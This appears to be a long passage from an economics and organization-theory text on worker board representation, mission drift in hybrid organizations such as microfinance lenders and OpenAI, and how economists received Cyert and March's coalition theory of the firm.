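Under codetermination, workers share control with shareholders without owning the firm. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) describes the German rules. In firms with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. In larger firms they elect half, but the shareholders have a tie-breaking vote. Workers can also elect works councils, which share workplace decisions about matters such as working hours and dismissal procedures.

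Whether workers hold a third or half of the board seats matters most when shareholders disagree. Workers with three of nine seats need two of the six shareholder representatives to form a majority, while workers with ten of twenty seats need only one. If the shareholders are united, the workers lose on either board.

Gorton and Schmid (2000), in *Class Struggle inside the Firm*, asked what the additional seats cost shareholders. They started with the 250 largest listed German companies outside finance and compared each firm's stock market value with the book value of its equity from 1989 to 1993. Since only large firms must give workers half the seats, an effect of size could look like an effect of the seats. Gorton and Schmid therefore allowed for almost any smooth relationship between size and value before estimating the effect of the seats.

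Gorton and Schmid found that firms where workers held half the supervisory board seats traded at a 26% discount to firms where they held a third. In the published version, *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004), the discount was 31%. Firms with equal representation also had more people on the payroll. Gorton and Schmid suggested that workers might be taking more of the surplus, or changing the firm's objective by using it to insure themselves against layoffs and wage cuts. Shareholders seemed to respond by linking the supervisory board's pay to performance and by making the firm borrow more, which commits cash to lenders before workers can bargain for it.

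A loss of this size should make owners try hard to avoid the rule. If a company worth €1 billion has 1,990 employees, and hiring another 20 would cost its shareholders €260 million, it should hire contractors instead. Many firms would then have just under 2,000 employees, and few would have just over. Jäger and colleagues point out that several studies looked for such a cluster and found none. Gorton and Schmid suggested that outsourcing or becoming a partnership might cost more than giving workers the seats, but this seems unlikely to hold for nearly every firm close to the limit. Gorton and Schmid's estimate may still partly reflect other differences between large and medium-sized companies.

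### The German reform of 1994

A 1994 change in German law provided a better comparison. Until then, stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board even if they had fewer than 500 employees. The government wanted to abolish this rule for smaller firms, but the opposition wanted to keep it. In a late compromise, parliament abolished it only for those incorporated on or after 10 August 1994. A firm that had registered a few weeks earlier had to keep its worker representatives permanently.

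*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared stock corporations founded up to two years before and after that date. Founders had no clear warning of the compromise, and the data show no sign that they delayed registering to benefit from it. As a further check, the study used limited liability companies of the same ages, which the change didn't affect.

The main question was whether board seats help workers raise their pay. If so, the seats might also discourage investment. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, adds €150,000 to revenue and has no resale value. If workers can wait until the firm has bought it and then bargain for half the €150,000, the owners get back only €75,000, so they won't buy it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that codetermination would have this effect on a large scale, with workers "eating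 it up" until the country had less capital and lower output.

Jäger and colleagues found neither higher pay nor lower investment in firms with worker representatives. The estimated effects on firms' pay levels ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, none clearly different from zero, and the more precise comparisons ruled out effects above about 4%. Firms with worker representatives had, if anything, more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker. The estimates range from 56% to 80% more, but the margins of error are too wide to take the size seriously.

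They also examined how much workers gain when their firm does well. Among the newer corporations, which had no worker representatives on the board, a firm with 10% higher productivity paid its workers about 0.7% more. The figure was almost the same in the older corporations, which did have them. Workers on the board therefore didn't seem to bargain for a larger share of what the firm produced.

This is good evidence about the effect of giving workers a third of the board seats in small and medium-sized firms. The main comparison covers just 229 stock corporations, few of which ever reached 500 employees, and it provides little evidence about companies like Volkswagen, where workers elect half the board. Workers might also want things other than pay from a board. The study found no clear effect on how often employees left or how long they stayed, which counts against a large gain in job security,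 but it did not track decisions such as which plant to close.

### Evidence from other countries

Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991. Jäger and colleagues report in their review that pay rose by an estimated 1.6%, which is not clearly different from zero, and that the share of employees who left their jobs without moving to another fell by about two percentage points. A study of Norway by other researchers found no effect on pay.

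The review also compares countries before and after ten reforms in a sample of 14 European democracies. It finds no clear effect on wages, productivity, investment or strikes. This evidence is weaker because countries often passed these laws during crises and alongside other reforms, and many already had similar informal arrangements.

Jäger and Schoefer took part in the German study, the Finnish study and both reviews, so the conclusions of these papers are not independent. Other researchers found similar results when large French firms had to add worker representatives in 2015. Their finding strengthens the evidence because French industrial relations are much more hostile than German or Finnish ones.

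Studies of boards where workers have half the seats are fewer and less consistent. In an early one, Jan Svejnar found that full parity in coal and steel was associated with wages about 6% higher. Kim, Maug and Schneider found that workers in firms with half the seats had slightly lower wages but more protection from layoffs. That resembles the choice the cooperatives made, and it fits Gorton and Schmid's suggestion that workers use the firm as insurance. If that suggestion is right, a researcher who looked only at wages could conclude that workers had gained nothing, even though they had changed the firm's policy.

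### Whether the seats carry power

The simplest explanation for the small effects is that most of these laws transfer little power. Worker representatives are nearly always in a minority, so united shareholders can overrule them. Representatives often report having little influence. In a Finnish survey that Jäger and colleagues cite, 30% of those on boards thought they could improve working conditions, 15% thought they could affect wages and fewer than 5% strategy. Representatives in several countries said that managers usually made strategic decisions elsewhere before bringing them to the board. Danish representatives were more positive, with 55% claiming a reasonable or high degree of influence in general.

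Votes on German supervisory boards are often unanimous, but this unanimity is hard to interpret. Managers may drop a plan before the meeting because they expect the workers to oppose it, or the workers may go along with plans they can't stop. Jäger and colleagues doubt that a minority of worker representatives would have much influence over wages in particular, because shareholders care too much about wages to give way. Worker representatives also have a legal duty to the company as a whole, and the supervisory board doesn't set wages directly.

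Board seats may also add little to the influence workers already have. Jäger and Schoefer note that many European workplaces involve workers informally, and that unions and employers' associations often negotiate minimum wages for a whole industry. We can't tell from the European evidence whether a board seat would matter more in a country without these arrangements, or less because workers would have no union or works council to support them.

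Employers' opinions suggest that the number of seats workers hold matters. The review by Jäger and colleagues cites a survey in which 71% of German executives opposed abolishing minority representation for workers, though executives had a lower opinion of boards where workers held half the seats. Employers have little reason to oppose minority representation if it does them no harm. When workers have half the votes, they need only one ally among the owners, and at Volkswagen that ally was the state of Lower Saxony.

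## What happens in organizations with two missions

Some organizations commit themselves to two aims from the start, unlike Volkswagen, where Lower Saxony has to bargain for jobs with owners who care mainly about money. A microfinance lender, for example, makes very small loans to poor people and also tries to earn enough from those loans to stay in business. Researchers call such organizations hybrids. *Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) defines hybridity as a combination of identities, forms or logics that would not conventionally go together, where a logic is a shared idea of what an organization should do and how.

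Members of a hybrid organization still have to settle how much money and attention each mission gets, even though nobody has to argue that both matter. Mission drift is a lasting shift away from one of the missions.

### How a mission loses ground

Suppose a workshop trains long-term unemployed people by having them repair bicycles, which it then sells. Before a busy summer, the manager hires an applicant who can already repair bicycles, because she has no time to teach a beginner. A bank then lends the workshop money for a second shop and asks for monthly sales figures. The manager can check sales every Friday, but she won't know for a year whether a former trainee has kept a job, so staff meetings are mostly about sales. When she retires, the board picks a successor who used to run ordinary bicycle shops and regards slow trainees as a cost. Ten years after opening, the workshop sells far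 more bicycles, but most of its trainees could have found work without its help.

Each of these decisions was reasonable, and nobody voted to stop helping the unemployed. The people who never got a place lost the most, and they had no way to complain.

### Whom to hire

Battilana and Dorado's *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010) compares two pioneers of commercial microfinance in Bolivia, Banco Solidario and Caja de Ahorro y Prestamo Los Andes. Both needed loan officers who understood banking as well as poverty, but hardly anyone did. Banco Solidario hired people with experience in one or the other. Los Andes mostly hired beginners and trained them itself.

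According to Smith and Besharov's summary of the results, former bankers and social workers bring valuable experience but form competing groups. A lender can avoid this conflict by hiring people without experience and teaching them to focus on running the operation well. Battilana and Dorado concluded that a hybrid organization needs a common identity that balances its two logics.

This is plausible because hiring affects who will later bargain over the organization's goals. But two banks differ in many ways besides hiring, and a lack of conflict doesn't prove that a bank is fulfilling both missions. Loan officers who have learned to care about smooth operations may not object if the bank gradually stops lending to its poorest clients.

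### Dividing the practices instead of the goal

*Inside the hybrid organization* (Pache and Santos, 2010) examines four French enterprises that resemble the bicycle workshop. They hire long-term unemployed people for up to two years, in fields such as recycling and temporary work, and sell what the workers produce. France had about 1,100 such enterprises, which earned on average 80% of their revenue from sales.

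Everyone Pache and Santos interviewed agreed that the goal was to get unemployed people back into work. An outsider that controls a resource can protect a mission as well as weaken it, and the French state helps protect this one. It accredits the enterprises, subsidizes them, and requires them to recruit from people the national employment agency has identified as needing help. One expert said the main risk was hiring people who didn't need help. "Everyone has done that occasionally," he added, but the agency's checks prevented anyone from doing it systematically.

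The disagreements were about methods, such as whether local sites should be independent or use volunteers. Pache and Santos identified ten practices on which social workers and business people had opposite ideas. The four enterprises therefore made 40 choices, and in 30 of them they adopted one side's practice in full instead of compromising or only pretending to adopt it. A recycling company, for instance, built a strong national brand, as a business would, but local nonprofits owned its commercial sites and received the profits. Like the departments that traded votes on the assembly line and the showrooms, each side got everything it wanted on some matters. Pache and Santos suggest that half-measures are riskier because they may satisfy nobody.

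Unexpectedly, a temporary-work enterprise with roots in the social sector adopted six commercial practices out of ten, while one founded by a multinational company adopted six social ones. Officials had told the multinational's people not to bother applying for accreditation, so they had to prove their good intentions. The other enterprise already had a good reputation and could choose more freely. An enterprise's commercial methods are therefore weak evidence that its goals are commercial. All four enterprises were larger than average for their industries, though, so the study doesn't show whether less successful ones made similar choices.

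### Fixed limits on both sides

Smith and Besharov followed Digital Divide Data, a data-entry business in Cambodia and Laos, through its first ten years. Jeremy Hockenstein, an American consultant, founded it with four friends in 2001 to give disadvantaged people jobs, training and scholarships so they could move on to better work.

The company neglected its business mission first. Its human resources manager gave priority to orphans, disabled people and rural migrants, and said skills didn't matter. Some new employees typed about eight words a minute, and managers stayed late to redo their work. In October 2004 a new board member who ran a large business looked at the accounts and told the others the money would run out in less than three months.

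Smith and Besharov use the term "guardrails" for the people and rules that stopped the company from going too far toward either mission. The board included people from business and from nonprofits. From 2005 the company set goals for each mission, which worked much like minimum targets. These included $1 million in yearly revenue and 100 more employees moving into jobs that paid at least $100 a month. The company also kept separate accounts for its business and social costs, and appointed a full-time director for the social mission.

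These arrangements later protected the social mission too. In 2005 the company asked the general manager of its largest office to resign because he kept putting efficiency ahead of training. In 2008 a review of the three-year goals found that the business was doing well but the company had made little progress in spreading its model, so the board called for expansion to reach more people in need. By 2015 Digital Divide Data had more than 1,200 employees and over $11 million in revenue, and 900 people had moved on to better jobs.

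The guardrails stayed in place while the company kept changing where it operated and whom it hired. Smith and Besharov argue that both features were necessary, but they studied only one company, which survived, and hybrids that failed may also have had separate goals and mixed boards. Digital Divide Data also kept receiving grants, including $1 million from the Skoll Foundation in 2008. Because donors paid for much of the social mission, the two missions competed for money less than they would have in a company that relied entirely on its customers.

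### Did microfinance lenders drift?

Microfinance is a good field for a larger test because thousands of lenders have the same two missions. Poorer people usually borrow less, so researchers often treat a rise in average loan size as a sign of mission drift.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, studied 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008. Older lenders did not make larger loans on average, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Lending to groups and in rural areas, which tends to reach poorer people, became more common, but lenders reported a weaker preference for female clients.

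This is fairly good evidence against drift in the industry as a whole, but lenders with small loans may have entered the sample late and hidden an increase in loan size at others. The lenders had also chosen to be rated, mostly to attract outside money, so they may not be typical.

Mersland and Strøm also found that loans were larger where lenders had higher profits or higher costs per client, and that costs mattered more. They concluded that lenders could best protect their poorer clients by becoming more efficient. Some of this relationship is arithmetic. If a lender charges 20 percentage points more on its loans than it pays for funds, it earns $40 on a $200 loan and $200 on a $1,000 loan. That income either covers costs or becomes profit, so the sum of cost and profit per client must rise with loan size. Mersland and Strøm tried to separate cause from effect by using lagged figures and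 national economic conditions, but acknowledged that the national measures were weak. Their explanation is therefore less certain than their finding that loans did not grow.

The results look different for nonprofit lenders that became shareholder-owned. D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2017) studied 66 of them in *From NGOs to Banks*. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, their average loan rose from $566 to $1,368. The change in ownership reduced the interest and fees they earned as a share of their lending by 3.9 percentage points. The same clients may have been getting cheaper credit, or the lenders may have found richer clients, whose larger loans cost less to administer per dollar. Roy Mersland, who also worked on this study, allows for both possibilities.

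Women's World Banking, which supports microfinance lenders, compared converted lenders with similar ones that had not converted, about 25 in all. MicroCapital reports that loans at the converted lenders were two to three times larger, but that Women's World Banking did not attribute the difference to the profit motive, because improving economic conditions might explain it. That explanation works only if conditions improved more where the converted lenders operated. Sherpa (2025), in *Paradigm Shift of Microfinance Institutions in Nepal*, found that both loan sizes and client numbers were growing at profit-oriented lenders, and interpreted this as drift.

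By contrast, *Performance and Trade-offs in Microfinance Organizations* (2007) found very little difference between nonprofit and shareholder-owned lenders in a sample of 200 from 54 countries. These lenders came from the more commercial part of the industry, so the nonprofits may already have resembled their competitors.

### Why loan size is a poor measure

Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, point out that a lender can make larger loans without abandoning any clients. Clients who repay a first loan often qualify for a bigger one. A lender may also take on better-off clients and use the profit to serve more poor people. They count larger loans as mission drift only if the better-off clients crowd out the poor ones.

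Suppose a lender starts with 1,000 poor clients who borrow $100 each. The table shows three ways its average loan could rise to $280.

| What happens | Poor clients | Better-off clients | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients repay and borrow more | 1,000 at $280 | None | $280 |
| Richer clients pay for poorer ones | 1,200 at $100 | 300 at $1,000 | $280 |
| Richer clients replace poorer ones | 800 at $100 | 200 at $1,000 | $280 |

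Only the last lender has drifted. Mersland and Strøm suggest two other measures, the average loan to new clients and the share of clients below a poverty line. The average loan to new clients would identify the lender whose clients are borrowing more, as long as its new clients still start at $100. The share of poor clients is 80% at both of the other lenders, so a researcher has to count the poor clients to tell those two apart.

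Comparing lenders across countries is also difficult because some places have more poor people than others. Armendáriz and Szafarz warn that a lender may seem to have left its mission when it merely works where few people are very poor. Lenders also have different missions, and one that never promised to reduce poverty can't drift from that goal. In 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC in Bangladesh, whose stated mission was to reduce poverty, and $199 at Spandana in India, which aimed to be a leading provider of financial services.

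### When members choose to change the mission

Digital Divide Data's founders had wanted to open offices in poor villages. By March 2005 they had three offices, all in cities, and the board spent four hours discussing what the social mission meant. The chair presented five interpretations, including helping the most disadvantaged, developing rural areas and expanding to other countries. The board decided that the main goal was a sustainable business that created opportunities for disadvantaged people. The company would no longer hire people just because they needed help.

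The board knew what it was giving up when the company's hiring changed between 2003 and 2007. It stated its reasons, kept measuring the social results, and three years later moved some of the emphasis back. In the terms of coalition theory, the members had renegotiated their policy commitments, although the change in hiring alone might look like drift. The bicycle workshop's members never renegotiated theirs, because nobody asked them whether they wanted easier trainees.

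A considered decision can still harm the people the mission was meant to help. Applicants with few skills lost their chance of a job and had no vote at the meeting. Because the change was a decision, we can identify who is responsible for it, but we still have to judge whether it was right.

### The bargaining over OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to its 2018 charter, its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. The charter states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but also that the mission will require substantial resources.

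To raise that money, OpenAI created a company in 2019 that could take investors but remained under the nonprofit's control. The company limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and anything above investors' limits would go to the nonprofit.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nobody seriously disputed its right to dismiss him. But Microsoft, the largest investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that the crisis put at risk.

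Microsoft's offer had improved the employees' best alternative, so they could credibly threaten to leave together. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. He regained his own board seat only in March 2024, after an outside law firm had reviewed the affair.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give investors ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up control of the company. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, disclosed the following April that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

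OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with both of them, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

| Party | What it could withhold | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their work | Altman's return and a mostly new board |
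| Investors | Money and computing power | Ordinary shares without a limit on returns, including about 27% of the company for Microsoft |
| The nonprofit's board | The chief executive's job and its consent to a new structure | About 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors |
| Attorneys general | Their consent | Continued nonprofit control and special rules on safety |

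Under the safety rules, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release. The mission would probably have lost more without the attorneys general, since employees and investors both had reasons to want ordinary shares.

OpenAI says it changed its structure to serve the mission. It argued that developing advanced AI costs far more than donors will give, that investors at this scale want conventional terms, and that the nonprofit's stake, then worth about $130 billion, made it one of the best-funded charities in history. According to OpenAI's summary of the law firm's review, the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

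Critics think OpenAI increasingly favors money over its mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and that it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In April 2025, former employees and others, including the economist Oliver Hart, published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general to stop the original restructuring plan because it would remove the nonprofit's control and the limits on investors' returns. The final agreement kept the nonprofit's control but not the limits. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

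OpenAI's restructuring was a considered decision in the same sense as Digital Divide Data's, since OpenAI announced it, defended it and changed it after objections. It also permanently gave up the nonprofit's right to all profits above the limits set by the earlier structure. If OpenAI's value stays below the point where the limits would have applied, the nonprofit loses nothing and gains a stake it can use sooner, but if AI becomes as profitable as investors hope, the nonprofit's loss could be enormous.

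It is harder to judge whether the nonprofit's control protects the mission. The best evidence would be a case in which the nonprofit made the company give up a lot of money for safety. Even without such a case, the control might matter, because managers may drop plans they expect the nonprofit to reject, as managers of German companies may do when they expect the supervisory board to object.

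## How economists and organization theorists received the theory

Some economists doubted the value of looking inside firms long before Cyert and March finished their book. In 1952 Edward Mason, commenting on a survey of research on business behavior, admitted "a lack of confidence in the marked superiority", for economic analysis, of this newer idea of the firm over the old one of a single entrepreneur. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon quoted Mason as one of several leading economists who were happy for others to study decisions in firms, provided they didn't claim to be doing economics.

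The economists who reviewed the 1963 book received it more warmly. Augier quotes Sidney Winter, later a pioneer of evolutionary economics, who wrote in the *American Economic Review* that the book delivered "a major blow" to the theory of the profit-maximizing firm because it offered a well-developed alternative. Martin Shubik called it a highly promising start. In the following decades, though, journals on organizations and management cited the book much more often than economics journals did.

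### Machlup's defence and Simon's reply

Fritz Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, gave the best-known defence of the older theory. He argued that the firm in price theory is a theoretical construct used to explain and predict how prices change when conditions change, and that it doesn't have to describe any real company. Langlois (1985) traces this view to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that people freely choose their ends and that economics studies what their situation allows them to do to pursue them.

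Machlup thought that behavioural theories did not compete with price theory because the two worked at different levels of generality. Cyert and March had themselves called the two approaches complementary. Suppose fifty firms make similar dishwashers and earn almost nothing on each one, and the government introduces a tax of €20 per machine. A firm that keeps its old price will lose nearly €20 on every sale, so it has to raise the price or eventually close. We can predict that dishwasher prices will rise without knowing whether the sales director or the production director has more influence.

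If only two firms made dishwashers and each earned €80 per machine, either could absorb the tax to protect its market share, pass it on, or use it as an excuse to raise the price by €30. These firms have far more choice than firms in a crowded market, so it helps to know what each is trying to achieve. Cyert and March had started from markets like this, with a few large sellers. Machlup's argument gives economists good reason to ignore coalitions when predicting prices in a crowded market, but little reason to do so when studying a firm like Volkswagen.

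Simon questioned whether even successful predictions about markets support the assumption that people maximize. Economists often cite the fact that people buy less of something when its price rises. But Gary Becker, who firmly believed in maximization, had shown in 1962 that many other decision rules produce the same result. Suppose shoppers each have €60 for tea and coffee and divide it at random. On average they spend €30 on tea, so they buy ten packets when the price is €3 and only six when it is €5, even though nobody has compared tea with coffee.

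Simon thought that some facts were easier to explain without maximization. Chief executives' pay, for example, rises much more slowly than the size of their companies. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates and by custom earns one and a half times as much as they do. A company with ten times as many employees needs one more layer of managers, so its chief executive earns 50% more. According to Simon, economists could derive this pattern from profit maximization only with very particular assumptions about how managerial ability is distributed.

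He also pointed out that researchers can watch people make decisions, so they don't have to judge a theory of decisions only by what happens in markets. He teased his opponents for believing that businessmen maximize while they themselves settled for any theory that was good enough.

These are effective replies, but they defend Simon's ideas better than March's. Tea drinkers who choose at random and managers who follow a customary pay scale have limited rationality, but they aren't bargaining over a goal. An economist could accept everything Simon said here and still treat the firm as one person who satisfices.

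### From bargains to contracts

Economists who did take up conflict inside the firm mostly kept March's idea that its members disagree, but made the members more rational. Oliver Williamson was already doing this in the 1963 book. Winter noted in his review that Williamson's chapter, unlike the rest, was about rational managers. By 1975 Williamson was arguing that managers pursue the aims of their own part of the firm and distort what they tell others in order to get their way.

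Williamson used this to explain why firms don't take over everything that markets do badly. If the appliance company's motor supplier exaggerates its costs to get a higher price, the company could buy the supplier, but the head of the new motor division may then exaggerate the same costs to get a bigger budget. Gibbons conjectures that Williamson got this part of his theory from March. Williamson's readers paid more attention to his account of when firms merge, perhaps because ownership of a factory is easier to observe than deception inside it.

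In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling agreed with Cyert and March that a firm is not an individual, but they described it as a set of contracts among individuals. A manager who owns his whole firm bears the full cost of a luxurious €50,000 office. If he has sold 90% of the shares, the office costs him only €5,000, and the other shareholders pay the rest. Investors who expect this will offer less for the shares, so the manager himself has a reason to accept audits or a contract that limits his spending.

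Jensen and Meckling, like Cyert and March, denied that the firm is a single actor, but the two pairs asked different questions. Jensen and Meckling wanted to know what it costs to make managers serve the owners, so they already took the owners' interests as the standard for what the firm should do. Jensen later argued explicitly that managers need a single objective. For Cyert and March, the owners were one group among several, and many of the promises members made to one another were too vague to put in an enforceable contract. The political scientist David Hart, in *The Political Theory of the Firm*, suggests that we might treat the unified, rational firm as a special case of the contractual theory, in which the incentives of everyone acting for the firm happen to align.

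### The cost of lobbying the boss

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts came closer to March's picture in 1988 with their work on "influence activities", the things people do to sway a decision in their favour at the expense of their ordinary work.

Nora and Paul are equally likely to get a promotion worth €20,000 to either of them. Each hour that one of them spends preparing a case raises that person's chance by one percentage point and lowers the other's by the same amount. An hour of this lobbying is therefore worth 0.01 × €20,000 = €200. Lobbying gets more tiresome as it goes on, so Nora would need at least €10 to make the first hour worth her effort, €20 for the second, and so on. She stops after twenty hours because she would need more than €200 for another. Paul does the same.

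Their chances are still 50% each, and the company has lost forty hours of work, which cost it €4,000 if an hour is worth €100. Even if the boss knows exactly how much both of them exaggerate and allows for it, Nora can't stop, because a modest application would then make her look worse than she is.

The company can reduce the waste in two ways:

- **Make the decision matter less to the candidates.** If the company raises pay in the lower job until the promotion is worth only €5,000, an hour of lobbying is worth €50 and each candidate stops after five hours.
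- **Take away the boss's discretion.** If the company always promotes whoever has been there longest, lobbying is useless. It will sometimes promote the wrong person, but if that costs less than €4,000 on average, seniority is better than the open contest.

In the example, the company promotes by seniority or refuses to hear arguments because its employees are clever, though an outsider might think the company stupid for doing so. Gibbons bases his interpretation of March on cases like this one. He reads Simon as asking why organizations are more rational than their members, and March as asking why they are less rational. He thinks both can be true of the same organization, but that March's question is more useful for understanding real ones.

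He also describes a 2015 model by Michael Powell that combines influence activities with Williamson's theory. When two firms merge, one boss controls more decisions, so employees have more to gain by influencing her. The merged firm therefore needs more rules to limit their attempts. Powell thus treats red tape as something large firms choose, whereas Williamson had treated it as an unavoidable drawback of merging.

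March's influence on this work is harder to judge. Cyert and March wrote in 1963 that people would bias the information they pass on and that others would adjust for the bias, which anticipated models that economists published from the 1970s onward. But Gibbons acknowledges that economists often developed these ideas without knowing of March's work. They also left out much of the coalition theory. In the example of Nora and Paul, both lobby a boss who decides alone, and neither offers the other anything. Gibbons wrote in 2019 that economists remained "distinctly behind" on coalitions and had not yet formally modeled even the basics of Cyert and March's view, let alone tested them.

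### Why organization theorists studied learning instead

Organization theorists admired the book from the start but used it selectively. In *Neo-Carnegie*, Gavetti, Levinthal and Ocasio (2007) complained that researchers who relied on the Carnegie School had moved away from its interest in how organizations make decisions and toward learning, routines and change. They listed conflict of interest as one of the school's four pillars, along with bounded rationality, specialized decision-making structures, and routine-based behaviour and learning. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, from the same year, likewise names organizational learning and evolutionary economics as the fields extending the book's propositions.

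The most likely reason is that bargaining is harder to study than aspiration levels. A researcher can take twenty years of published accounts, calculate each insurer's aspiration level from its past results and those of its rivals, and see what the insurer does when it falls short. To study bargaining, she has to persuade executives to tell her whom they formed alliances with. David Hart found that his interviews about tensions within companies often produced "spin", because everyone wanted the firm to look united.

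The theory of learning is also easy to detach from the rest. Given an aspiration level, we can describe a firm as one decision maker who searches for something better after a bad year, and ignore the bargain that produced the aspiration. Many studies in the Carnegie tradition therefore treat the firm as an individual, though a less capable one than the textbook firm. Even models with several decision makers often leave out conflict of interest. Levinthal and Pham describe models of voting in which members have equal weight and disagree only about what would be best for the organization.

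Researchers continued to study power under other names, such as resource dependence. Some also tried to reconnect the theory's parts. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm*, for example, combined Cyert and March's work with the economist Edith Penrose's 1959 theory of how firms grow, and argued that conflict within a firm affects how it uses its slack.

Confusion over the meaning of "coalition" probably hurt the theory's reception. Stevenson, Pearce and Porter (1985), in *The Concept of "Coalition" in Organization Theory and Research*, complained that organization theorists had left the term ill defined. They wanted to reserve it for groups that people deliberately form outside the official structure to act together on an issue. *The implications of coalition forms for work role innovation* (2014) similarly defines coalitions as informal groups within organizations and sorts them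 into lobbies, cartels, circles and alliances.

Cyert and March meant something much broader. In their sense, the computer maker Zap was a coalition of its executives, engineers, investors and customers. In the narrower sense, Zap had no stable coalitions. Someone who finds that a firm has no coalitions has therefore learned about its internal politics, but hasn't refuted the claim that its goals come from bargaining. Murad Mithani and Jonathan O'Brien still thought the question worth a long review in 2021, which they called *So What Exactly Is a "Coalition" Within an Organization?*

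Interest has picked up since about 2019, when Zhang and Greve published their study of coalitions on Chinese boards. Levinthal and Pham followed with a simulation in 2024 and drew attention to March's 1994 point that a member can be powerful simply because her wishes are close to everyone else's. If the production, finance and sales directors all want a new warehouse, they can support one another without giving anything up, whereas a director who wants something nobody else wants has to make concessions to win each vote. Measures of power based only on money or rank would not capture this advantage.

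### Companies as political actors

March wrote his 1962 article for political scientists, but they too have usually treated a company as a single person with clear goals. David Hart argues that this approach works well for some purposes. For instance, firms that depend on government contracts lobby more, as we would expect if firms weigh the cost of lobbying against its benefits. He recommends also using the contractual and behavioural theories, because each draws attention to different things.

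A researcher using the contractual theory would ask whether lobbyists serve their employers. Rogan Kersh followed eleven lobbyists around Washington and found that they had a lot of freedom to pursue their own policy preferences, which sometimes conflicted with their employers'. A researcher using the behavioural theory would look at habits. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, forbade corporate campaign contributions in the 1970s, and his successors kept the ban. In 2000 only nine of the hundred largest American companies, including IBM, had neither set up a fund for political donations nor given unrestricted money to the parties. Hart thinks that IBM's routines and culture made a change hard to imagine. But a reputation for staying out of party politics could also have been good for business, so we can't tell from the ban alone which theory is right.

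Hart draws on Cyert and March mostly for routines of this kind. The coalition idea appears mainly in his account of Cathie Jo Martin's study of US health policy. She argued that a company's position on health reform depended partly on an alliance between its personnel managers, who dealt with the rules of government insurance, and the policy specialists in its government affairs office. Two companies with the same medical costs could therefore take different positions because only one of them employed such people.

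### Could the theory turn out to be wrong?

Critics can fairly complain that the theory is too easy to apply after the event. If Volkswagen keeps building cars in Emden, one can say the workers were strong, and if it stops, that the shareholders were, so the theory doesn't predict which will happen. Defenders of maximization have a similar problem, and George Stigler claimed in 1975 that "there is no alternative hypothesis" to it, but the objection to the coalition theory still stands.

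Part of the theory really is untestable. No observation could refute the statement that people have goals and collectivities do not, because it is a proposal about how to use the word "goal". The claim that bargaining shapes what firms do is different. A researcher can test it if she establishes what each member wants and how much power each has before she looks at the decision. At least four predictions could then fail:

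- **A change in power should change policy even if the firm's prospects stay the same.** A profit maximizer would carry on as before. The studies of broken loan covenants and of division managers with a new chief executive come close to this test, and both found changes.
- **Power should affect policy most where members can't pay one another.** In the example based on Aoki's model, the stronger side could change the growth plan only when pay was fixed. The theory would be in trouble if power affected policy just as much in firms with flexible pay.
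- **Commitments should outlast the people who demanded them.** Suppose the appliance company's sales director leaves and some of his models start losing money. Budgets and precedent should protect those models for a while. If companies regularly drop such products as soon as they become unprofitable, Cyert and March were wrong about what holds a bargain together.
- **Open power struggles should help a firm adapt when its divisions mildly disagree, and hold it back when they strongly disagree.** This comes from Levinthal and Pham's simulation, and real firms might show no such pattern.

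The German reform of 1994 contradicted the prediction that board seats would raise workers' pay, but a defender of the theory could still reply that a third of the seats carries little power. If the only evidence for that reply is that pay didn't rise, the theory has explained nothing. The surveys of worker representatives are better evidence, because they measure power separately from pay. But a defender who relies on them can't use the same excuse if representatives elsewhere report a lot of influence over wages and pay there is no higher.

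## When bargaining parts amount to one utility maximizer

Bargaining can leave a firm with a single objective, as it did when the workers and owners in the first section agreed to value each job kept at €20,000 of profit. Economists and philosophers have worked out what conditions a group must meet for this to happen, and have debated whether its members have a reason to meet them. Most wrote about societies or single minds, but their results also apply to firms.

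### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the best-known of these results. Suppose every member of a group maximizes expected utility, and so does the group as a whole. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, so that it prefers one option to another if all its members do, and is indifferent if they all are. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

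U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

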